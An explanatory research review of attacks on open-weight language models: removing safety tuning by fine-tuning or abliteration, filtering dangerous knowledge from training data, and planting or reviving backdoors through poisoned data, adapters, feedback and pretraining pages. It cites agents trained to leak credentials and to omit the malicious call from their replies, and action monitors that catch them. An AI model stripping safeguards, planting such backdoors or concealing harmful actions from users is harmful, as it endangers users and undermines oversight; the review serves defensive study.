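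For all 21 models, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within this limit. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, the technique Murphy, Bowen and colleagues used against fine-tuning services. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84, only slightly above the 0.81 to 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning, so an attacker hardly needs the more sophisticated technique. Size did not protect two larger models, which were tested in smaller searches. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.93.

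A few of the models were already fairly harmful before any attack. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 0.64, so its final score of 0.90 partly reflects weak safety tuning. The 10% limit is also relative to each model's starting point, which makes a defence that has already damaged the model look better than it is. TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18% before the attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap comes from answers in the wrong format, but most comes from wrong answers.

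Hossain and colleagues also built 21 defended models by applying seven defences to three base models. With four of the defences, including Booster and SDD, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

Some of these defences work better against the weaker attackers they were designed for. Hossain and colleagues tested an attack limited to 64 training steps, with only 2% harmful data. With its settings tuned against this attack, Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, harmfulness still reached 0.82 or higher with every tuned defence they tried. Booster might therefore be worth having in a fine-tuning service, where an attacker has to hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, but someone who has downloaded the model can train for longer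 and on more harmful data.

### Attacks without training

Attackers may not need to train the model, although these defences assume that they will. A safety-tuned model has usually learned dangerous facts from its original training data and has only been taught not to repeat them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against two known attacks that need no training. One, called abliteration, edits the weights to suppress an internal direction associated with refusing. The other writes the beginning of the model's answer for it.

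Abliteration was much the stronger of the two on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully before and after it, on three standard sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Ordinary safety tuning | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13%, then 85% | 2%, then 73% | 5%, then 26% |
| AdvBench | 5%, then 97% | 0%, then 96% | 4%, then 62% |
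| HarmBench | 7%, then 97% | 1%, then 93% | 29%, then 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection against abliteration on two of the three sets, probably because it penalizes training on harmful examples and abliteration involves no such training.

TAR resisted attack better, but its figures are harder to interpret. Kuo and colleagues write in their summary that success rates started below 10%, yet the TAR model answered 29% of the HarmBench prompts before any attack, four times as many as the model without TAR. They also report two results for what they describe as the same full search against TAR on HarmBench, 33% in one table and 77% in another.

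The attack success rates somewhat favour the attacker, because a prompt counts as a success if any of 96 variants of the edit works. Trying ten variants, chosen using separate prompts, still achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the defence's own training, which reduced the success of their attacks by 10–20%. This modest gain again came from preparing the model for an attack the developer already knows about.

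### Claimed and tested resistance

According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test these defences, even the best withstand only several hundred training steps.

Some of this contrast comes from the units. Hossain and colleagues give both sides of it in steps, but one step usually processes several examples. At eight examples per step, as in Zloczower and colleagues' attack, 500 steps process 4,000 examples. The outside tests could therefore be consistent with a claim of resistance to a few thousand examples, but not to tens of thousands.

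There is better evidence that outside testing changes the conclusions drawn about a defence. Zloczower and colleagues describe earlier work by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), who retested the defences RepNoise and TAR. Changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule or the data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original papers. People who propose a defence naturally tune it against the attacks they have in mind, but an attacker can try others.

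A defence that withstands thousands of training steps would not necessarily deter an attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A useful measure of the resources an attack requires would have to include data and expertise as well as the number of steps.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals will not reveal something it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore filtered biology relevant to weapons out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

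Their filter first checked documents for key terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the topic. It flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training set for containing enough of these terms. The strictest version discarded all the flagged documents. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, passed them to a small classifier that picked out harmless ones to keep, which nearly halved the number discarded in that phase. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

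O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test that serves as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

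The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful topics.

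This is the most promising result against an attacker who holds the weights, but 10,000 steps is still a small obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more. They think good training data may be the real bottleneck, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That cost would deter many people from compiling such a dataset, but if someone published one, other attackers could use it for free.

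Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. The danger is smaller here, because a person who has found the right document can read it without a model, but a model might still help them understand it or combine it with other documents. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the combined defences withstood further training and a helpful passage together.

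Filtering works better against some kinds of harm than others. A recipe or laboratory technique appears in relatively few documents, whereas a willingness to be rude or to help with a crime does not depend on any particular fact. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why filtering toxic text has sometimes made models less robust. Computer security poses a different problem because the knowledge needed to attack a system is closely tied to the knowledge needed to defend it. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, which suggests that the results depend a good deal on how a developer filters the data.

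Recent work has tried to make filtering more precise and harder to reverse. Filtering out whole documents can remove too much good data, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removes individual tokens instead. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses the discarded documents as negative examples. Every 50 training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting them.

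The experiments used models with up to about one billion parameters, with medicine as the unwanted subject. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed before the model could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens to overcome filtering alone and 2.09 million to overcome the combined method, about 20 times as many. For the smallest model, the combined method required only three times as many tokens as filtering alone, so the advantage may keep growing with model size.

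The figure of 0.10 million tokens for filtering alone is far lower than O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million. The studies differ in model size, subject and filter, but the main reason for the gap is probably that they measured different things. A model can become much better at predicting medical abstracts by picking up their style and vocabulary, while WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge. Whichever measure is right, even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text on which Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model.

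Some developers already depend on filtering their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, an open DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Nobody yet knows whether the findings on language models carry over to DNA and protein models.

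### Altered models in circulation

People routinely remove safeguards from open-weight models outside the laboratory. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers.

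A free tool released in November 2025 reduced abliteration to a single command. People published about 89 new altered models a month before its release and about 338 a month over the following four and a half months.

In May 2026, the Financial Times used the tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The tool's creator said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called abliteration a known challenge for all open models.

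Counts of altered models run into the thousands but vary with the method. An NPR report, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, found over 6,000 abliterated models listed on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 in July using a slightly wider set of labels. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, did not rely on labels alone and had identified 11,598 altered models by March 2025. Some counts include copies and others do not, so they can't be added together.

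Download counts are an even rougher guide. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. The tool's creator claims 13 million downloads for models made with it. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, warns that automated systems and repeated downloads inflate such figures. The counts can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and run it for thousands of people.

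It is even harder to find out what people do with these models. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an altered model. A language model classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, but nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement, so the percentage is approximate. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. NPR mentions police simulating terrorist attacks and researchers studying computer security, but also a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an uncensored model about explosives. The clearest evidence of harm concerns image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

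Most people who want a model without refusals never have to attack one, because they can download a model that someone else has already altered. A defence that stops 99 attackers out of 100 achieves little if the hundredth publishes the altered model. Tamper resistance therefore has to withstand the most capable attacker willing to share their work, which is much harder than making the attack inconvenient for a typical user.

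Removing altered models from public platforms can make them harder to find, but it happens late. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models they identified. After 10a Labs collected its data, Hugging Face removed the profile and models of an account that had published 936 compressed copies, but other copies remained elsewhere. Three accounts had published 52% of all the compressed copies, so acting against the largest distributors would probably be more effective than acting against individual makers.

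Some people can use an altered model without downloading one. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that runs altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3 for its customers. The company markets the service for security testing and offers optional moderation, but has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Such a company could choose to monitor its customers, as any other provider can.

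People who use altered models also have to trust whoever altered them. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through many hands, which gives more people a chance to insert a backdoor. Someone who downloads an altered model to avoid refusals could also get hidden behaviour.

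## Poisoning a model that somebody else trains or updates

An owner who trains a model on somebody else's data may not know that the model is learning anything extra from it, whereas people who download an altered model to avoid refusals know that someone has changed it. The attacker doesn't have to modify the defended model directly, because the owner trains or updates it using a dataset, adapter, rating or file that the attacker supplied.

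Suppose a travel company downloads a language model, purifies it and trains it to book trips. It buys the training conversations from a contractor, later adds an adapter for French, and occasionally retrains the model on customers' ratings. The purification came before all of these, so it doesn't protect against anything hidden in them. The company would do better to check the model after adding the last untrusted data or adapter, and again whenever it adds more.

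### An old backdoor or a new one

If the company's model starts leaking customers' details whenever a certain phrase appears, whoever made the original model may have planted a backdoor that survived both the purification and the company's own training. That attacker would have acted once, before the defence, and needed no access afterwards. Alternatively, the contractor may have planted a new backdoor in a model that was clean when the company began to train it.

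Papers on "persistent" backdoors study survival, while papers on how little poison an attack needs mostly study planting. The two need different remedies, because a better purification method might have removed an old backdoor but could not have removed one planted later. In retuning, which falls between the two, new poison brings back what is left of an old backdoor. The company could not easily tell which had happened, since the model would behave the same way in each case.

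### How many poisoned examples are enough

Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safe, because a model trained on twenty times as much text would require twenty times as much poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

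The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to an attack on a defended model. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been safety-tuned, and trained it to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed when they increased the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

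Experiments with other kinds of backdoor also needed fairly few poisoned examples. *Malice in Agentland* trained agents to leak users' information while using tools or browsing the web. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to upload the user's credentials once the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year.

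| Experiment | Too few poisoned examples | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| *Malice in Agentland*, tool use | 40 (0% ASR), 80 (1%) | 100 (97%) |
| *Malice in Agentland*, web browsing | Fewer than 225 (0%) | 454 (99%) |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, stolen credentials | Fewer than 750 | Usually about 1,000 |
| *MetaBackdoor*, input length | – | 90 (91% on average) |

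The table does not support a single number for all attacks, because the tasks, models and definitions of success differ, and some triggers are harder to learn than others. In *SilentCall*, each poisoned conversation had a clean counterpart that differed only in the year and the extra upload, so the model had to learn a very small cue. *Malice in Agentland* reported an ASR of 8% for a trigger made of random characters, compared with 98% for a natural-looking trigger of the same length.

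The thresholds are also less exact than they look. Pallakonda and colleagues carried out 161 training runs, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Near the threshold, the result depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs with identical data reached almost the same training loss, but their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A study that trains only one model at each dose could easily put the threshold in the wrong place.

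### Why clean data may not dilute the poison

In the 161 runs, the effect of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned examples, and their share of the data made no consistent difference. An owner therefore has little reason to expect that adding plenty of good data will offset a bad dataset.

Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small poisoned set which failed to plant a backdoor by itself could plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task in the same format. They explain that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous, because they all show bad behaviour and the model could link it to the trigger, the task or the format. The clean examples show normal behaviour on the same task in the same format, which leaves the trigger as the obvious difference.

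The results in *SilentCall* fit this account. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor activated it almost only on inputs with the trigger. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The others often uploaded credentials on ordinary requests too, which makes them much easier to catch. The travel company's own clean conversations could therefore make a contractor's backdoor harder to notice.

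None of the experiments in the table started from a purified model, so they show how many examples an attacker needs to implant a new backdoor, not to restore an old one. Repeating the *SilentCall* runs on a purified model and a clean one would show how many fewer examples the attacker needs when the model used to have a backdoor. If the threshold fell from 750 examples to 50, purifying a model before training it on outside data would leave a serious weakness, but if it fell only to 700, the old backdoor would hardly matter.

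### Getting the examples into the data

Anthropic points out in its summary of the 2025 study that the main difficulty for attackers has always been getting any particular page into the training data, rather than the number of examples. An attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer. It is also unclear whether the constant number holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might reach fine-tuning data by joining the outside contractors who write examples, but they note that the practicality of this is less well studied.

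A contractor who supplies a whole dataset has no such difficulty. *Malice in Agentland* poisoned 100 of about 4,000 examples in its tool-use experiments, and the resulting agents completed as many ordinary tasks as those trained on clean data. An owner who judges a dataset by how much it improves the model would probably be satisfied with the poisoned one.

*Malice in Agentland* also describes a way to poison a model without access to the dataset. Developers often let a strong model, the teacher, carry out tasks on websites or with software tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper model on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can hide instructions in it. If the teacher follows them, the developer's own recording becomes a poisoned training example.

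In the tool-use version, 5% of the recordings contained the malicious action. Training on them raised the rate at which the student model obeyed the same hidden instructions from 17% to 100%. In the web version, the rate rose from 41% to 92%. The starting rates matter because the trigger is itself an instruction to misbehave, which many agents would sometimes follow without any poisoning.

Screening helped only a little. The best of four screening models caught 69% of the poisoned web recordings without flagging any clean ones, but it missed several hundred. On the tool-use data, the most sensitive screening model caught 21% of the poisoned recordings and flagged half of the clean ones. *Malice in Agentland* argues that the remaining poisoned recordings would be enough for a successful attack, because fewer were enough when the attacker poisoned the dataset directly. This is plausible, but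 the direct-poisoning experiments used a different trigger, and nobody trained a model on the screened data to check.

### Adapters and models from a public hub

An attacker who publishes a finished adapter or model is not limited by thresholds, because they control the whole training run and can use as much poison as they like. Li and colleagues treat the release of adapters as a separate kind of access, in which other people download the attacker's file and merge it into their own models. Merging it into a purified model offers no protection, since the backdoor is in the adapter.

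When the trigger was present, the *SilentCall* agents made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of requests, nearly always alongside the call the user wanted. In the main tests, their replies never mentioned it, so a victim reading them might not notice the attack. An ordinary model shown the same upload in the conversation mentioned it more than 90% of the time, so the poisoned agents had learned not to. They learned this without special training, because the replies in the poisoned conversations came from clean ones, which had no malicious call to mention.

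Standard benchmarks did not distinguish these agents from harmless ones trained the same way. Checking each action before the agent took it worked much better. In Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor, a small classifier checks every call and sends suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones.

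All the malicious calls were the same command, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the monitor would do against other attacks. False alarms are also a problem. If the travel company's agent made 10,000 calls a day, the monitor would wrongly stop about 170 of them. But unlike any kind of purification, a monitor can catch a harmful action regardless of when or how the backdoor got into the model, as long as the action looks harmful.

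### Feedback and stored weights

Providers can also train on people's ratings of a model's answers. An attacker who rates answers could favour harmful ones whenever the prompt contains a chosen word, and training on those ratings could teach the model a backdoor. If a provider keeps collecting ratings after release, the attacker gets a new chance with every update, however well the provider defended the first version.

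*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a public model that Rando and Tramèr had backdoored through poisoned feedback. With the trigger present, the model answered 27% of harmful requests. Other models, backdoored through ordinary fine-tuning, mostly answered more than 90%, so poisoning feedback may be less effective. Raters have less control than people who write training examples, because they can usually only choose between answers the model has already produced. The provider can also discard ratings from people who often disagree with the other raters. However, none of the four defences that Zhang and colleagues applied to the feedback-poisoned model reduced its rate, which was between 28% and 39% afterwards.

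An attacker could also edit the weights or replace the model file after the owner has purified and stored the model. This requires breaking into the owner's computers or the channel that delivers the model. Editing is quick and needs few examples, but it seems to work less well than it used to. Li and colleagues ran several attacks under the same conditions and found that weight-editing methods that had succeeded on earlier models were much less effective on modern open ones. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026), BadEdit achieved an ASR of only 49–69% on three small models and reduced the smallest model's accuracy on the target task to 70%, about 20 points below the other backdoored versions.

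An intruder who can replace the whole file avoids these limits, and better purification would not stop them. The owner can instead record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file right after purifying it, then check that the file still matches each time the model loads. This catches any change to the stored file, but not later changes to the model in memory.

### Old backdoors that survive clean training

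*Malice in Agentland* found that training backdoored public models on clean data did not weaken the backdoor. The high share of poisoned data used to plant it may explain some of this persistence. Half of the training data was poisoned in the tool-use case and a quarter in the web case, although 2.5% and 1% had been enough.

Another experiment used a lower poisoning rate of 5%. The researchers then gave the poisoned agent three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Its task completion rate rose by about ten percentage points, but the attack success rate stayed at almost 100%. The trigger never appeared in this training, and even if it had, an agent that leaked data while completing its task would still have earned the full reward.

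Other backdoors do fade. Cui and colleagues planted one in three small language models, using rare words as the trigger, then fine-tuned the models on clean data for the same task, followed by programming and mathematics. On LLaMA3.2-1B, the ASR fell from 87% to 2%. To make the backdoor last, they then searched for trigger words that made the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss more similar. This principle is the opposite of SEAM's. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a small step of clean training also strengthens the backdoor. They measured the gradients at the model's last layer to save computation. With the chosen words, the ASR remained at 99–100% on all three models.

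This explanation is incomplete. On the smallest model, the cosine similarity of the two gradients was 0.60 with the optimised trigger and 0.20 with the ordinary one. Both are positive, so clean training should have reinforced both backdoors, but the ordinary one fell from 100% to 70% after the first round. A positive similarity implies reinforcement only for small steps, and the gradients change as the model changes.

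The optimised backdoor also survived partly because the owner kept mixing examples of the original task into the programming and mathematics training, so that the model would not forget that task. When Cui and colleagues left these examples out on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ASR fell to 67%. The attack on that model was also easier to detect than the paper suggests. After all the training, the backdoored version solved 41% of the mathematics problems and a clean version solved 59%, a gap that a careful owner would probably notice.

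Distillation, in which a new student model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing teacher model, removes many backdoors. If the student's training data never contain the trigger, the student can't learn the teacher's response to it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, got around this for image classifiers by using a pattern that already occurs in many ordinary pictures. They found such a pattern automatically and changed only the labels of the pictures that contained it in the teacher's training data. Many of the clean pictures used to train a student then also contained the pattern, so the student was trained on the teacher's wrong answers.

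| Backdoor | Later clean training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking agent (*Malice in Agentland*) | Reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Rare words, LLaMA3.2-1B (Cui and colleagues) | Same task, then code and mathematics | 87% | 2% |
| Optimised words, LLaMA3.2-1B (Cui and colleagues) | Same task, then code and mathematics | 100% | 100% |
| Artificial patch (Lee and colleagues) | Distillation | 99.1% | 0.1% |
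| Natural pattern (Lee and colleagues) | Distillation | 100% | 96.7% |

When Lee and colleagues removed the attacker's target class from the pictures used for distillation, their method's ASR on the student dropped to zero. An owner would not know which class to remove, but distilling on data from a different source might sometimes stop the attack by luck.

### Backdoors from before the first defence

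An attacker who poisons web pages acts before any safety tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied such an attack from start to finish. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then trained each model further as an agent that runs commands on a computer. This later training used no poisoned data and included examples of safe behaviour.

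The backdoor survived later training. When a user's request mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name, the largest model produced a command to download and run the attacker's program on 92.7% of test prompts. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations, which reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model the rule as if it were a fact, which later training was not designed to correct.

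The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of the agent's 32 attempts contained the command. An agent that produced the command on 8% of attempts would score about 93%, assuming the attempts were independent. The measure makes sense for an attacker who can wait for many users, but it is not the chance that any one user comes to harm.

The 0.1% dose also amounted to roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500, using a string of unusual characters as the trigger, and the final agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The same kind of trigger had reached about 10% with the full dose. So a few hundred documents may be enough to make a model print gibberish, but this experiment gives no reason to think they could plant a reliable backdoor in an agent that then goes through normal training. Souly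 and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety tuning, and they found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

Attack success rose with model size in all of Hu and colleagues' main experiments. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but results from three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, are weak evidence about much larger models.

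### What it costs to remove a persistent backdoor

Owners can usually push a defence further if the first attempt fails, but the model may lose some of its usefulness. Zhang and colleagues measured this on Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor they had designed to survive safety training. When the trigger is present, the model begins its answer with a normal refusal and then gives the harmful content anyway. Because the opening looks like an ordinary refusal, further safety training has less to correct there. They applied increasing amounts of safety training and of pruning, and measured general ability with MMLU-Pro:

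| Treatment | ASR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.2% |
| Safety training, 3 epochs | 98.1% | 42.3% |
| Safety training, 5 epochs | 85.6% | 41.8% |
| Safety training, 7 epochs | 4.3% | 38.1% |
| Pruning 30% of weights | 98.1% | 38.3% |
| Pruning 40% of weights | 60.6% | 33.7% |
| Pruning 50% of weights | 0.9% | 21.8% |

Seven epochs of safety training nearly eliminated the backdoor but reduced general ability by nine points. More than half of this loss came in the first three epochs, which had almost no effect on the backdoor. An owner who stopped there would have had a less capable model with the backdoor almost intact. Without knowing the trigger, they could not have measured the attack success rate to find this out.

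A clean model given the same training might lose some ability too, as Xu and colleagues found with image classifiers. This makes no difference to the owner, who has to treat the model either way, but it matters to researchers, who might be able to reduce the loss with better training data.

Removing a backdoor can take little training if the defender finds the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in hidden words throughout a text instead of working from left to right. Once a search had identified the trigger, 600 steps of training on 512 clean prompts reduced the average ASR from 95% to 1%, while the usefulness score fell only from 3.57 to 3.56.

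An owner who doesn't know the trigger may still have a better option than training for longer. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested planting a second backdoor, with a trigger the defender knows, and then training the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The hope is that the unknown backdoor will disappear along with the known one. In 115 experiments on agents built from Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In other cases the old trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action.

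The second step removed most of what was left. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5%. Usefulness fell by about four points in the version where the agent learned to carry on with its task. Installing several backdoors at once made them harder to erase, but the full procedure still cleared 19 of 21.

This is a much better result than clean fine-tuning achieved in *Malice in Agentland*, though the attackers in these experiments had not designed their backdoors to resist removal. Trying the procedure on Zhang and colleagues' backdoor would be a harder test. Huang and colleagues also found that the middle layers of one cleaned model still carried traces of the old trigger, even though the model behaved normally. A retuning test would show whether those traces make the backdoor easier to bring back.

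### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In all of these experiments, researchers planted the backdoor themselves and knew what to look for. The results show that the attacks can work, but not how often anyone carries them out.

Reports of malicious models on public hubs are not necessarily evidence of backdoors either, because some model files can contain ordinary program code that runs when someone loads the file. That code could steal passwords while the model behaves normally. Someone who takes over an abandoned publishing account could distribute malicious code, a backdoored model or both under a name that other people's software is already set up to accept. A code scanner will not find a backdoor in the weights, nor will purifying the weights remove malicious code. A report would count as a case of poisoning only if it showed that the model's behaviour had changed.

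Confirming that somebody had re-poisoned a purified model would take even more evidence. The owner would have to notice the bad behaviour, work out the trigger, and still have a copy of the model from just after purification to show that the backdoor was inactive then. They would also have to trace the backdoor's return to particular training data. Few companies keep such records, so a lack of published cases would be weak evidence that this rarely happens. It would be stronger evidence that crude attacks affecting many users at once are rare, because someone would probably notice those.

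Such cases might also be rare because only an attacker who knows the old trigger can benefit from reviving it. That attacker must also find a way to tamper with the data of an owner who happens to have purified that particular model.

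## How release decisions, standards and laws treat later modification

When developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, they do not know how often attackers will modify them, and they cannot withdraw the weights after release. Some have therefore begun to attack their own models before release to see how dangerous a modified version could become.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most detailed published example comes from OpenAI, which released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 after studying how dangerous modification could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and computer security, and called the procedure malicious fine-tuning. Other developers had mostly reported how often their published models refused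 harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this measured the wrong thing, since a determined attacker would modify the model first.

They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it in the dangerous skills, a step that most of the attacks on open-weight models described above do not include.

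The assumed attacker had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Removing only a model's refusals costs far less.

For biology, they trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it public and internal biology questions. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert mistakes into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For computer security, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. The model worked in a terminal with security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

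They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" capability level. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on the other three internal biology tests. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models did about equally well on average.

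Fine-tuning made little difference in computer security, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from weak general skills. For example, models wasted time on slow commands or gave up too early, and training on a few hundred security puzzles would not easily fix such problems.

The comparison with other open-weight models was closer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best of them in biology, but on most of the tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competitors, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But they may have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss itself could become. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they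 did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though the attacker they assumed might well have tried that.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

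Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. When METR asked for clear criteria for High capability, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. The margin below the High threshold may have been small, since METR describes o3 as close to it. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, and fell short only at finding errors in protocols.

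METR also points out that the study didn't consider a biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker. Such a company might retrain the model heavily for honest reasons and publish the result, which somebody else could then misuse. Because the published weights remain available, later developers might also retrain them with better data and methods than OpenAI had in 2025. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

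### Have other developers done the same?

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, along with several image and video generators. Only gpt-oss came with a report of tests on deliberately altered versions. As far as they knew, it was the only frontier open-weight model for which a developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They counted only tests that developers reported, so other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

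Gpt-oss is no longer the only open-weight model whose developer tested altered versions before release. Thinking Machines, the company behind the Tinker service, released the 975-billion-parameter model Inkling on 15 July 2026 after testing versions with suppressed refusals, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* adds that the company fine-tuned both Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests. The altered models gave no help with computer attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open-weight models already provide.

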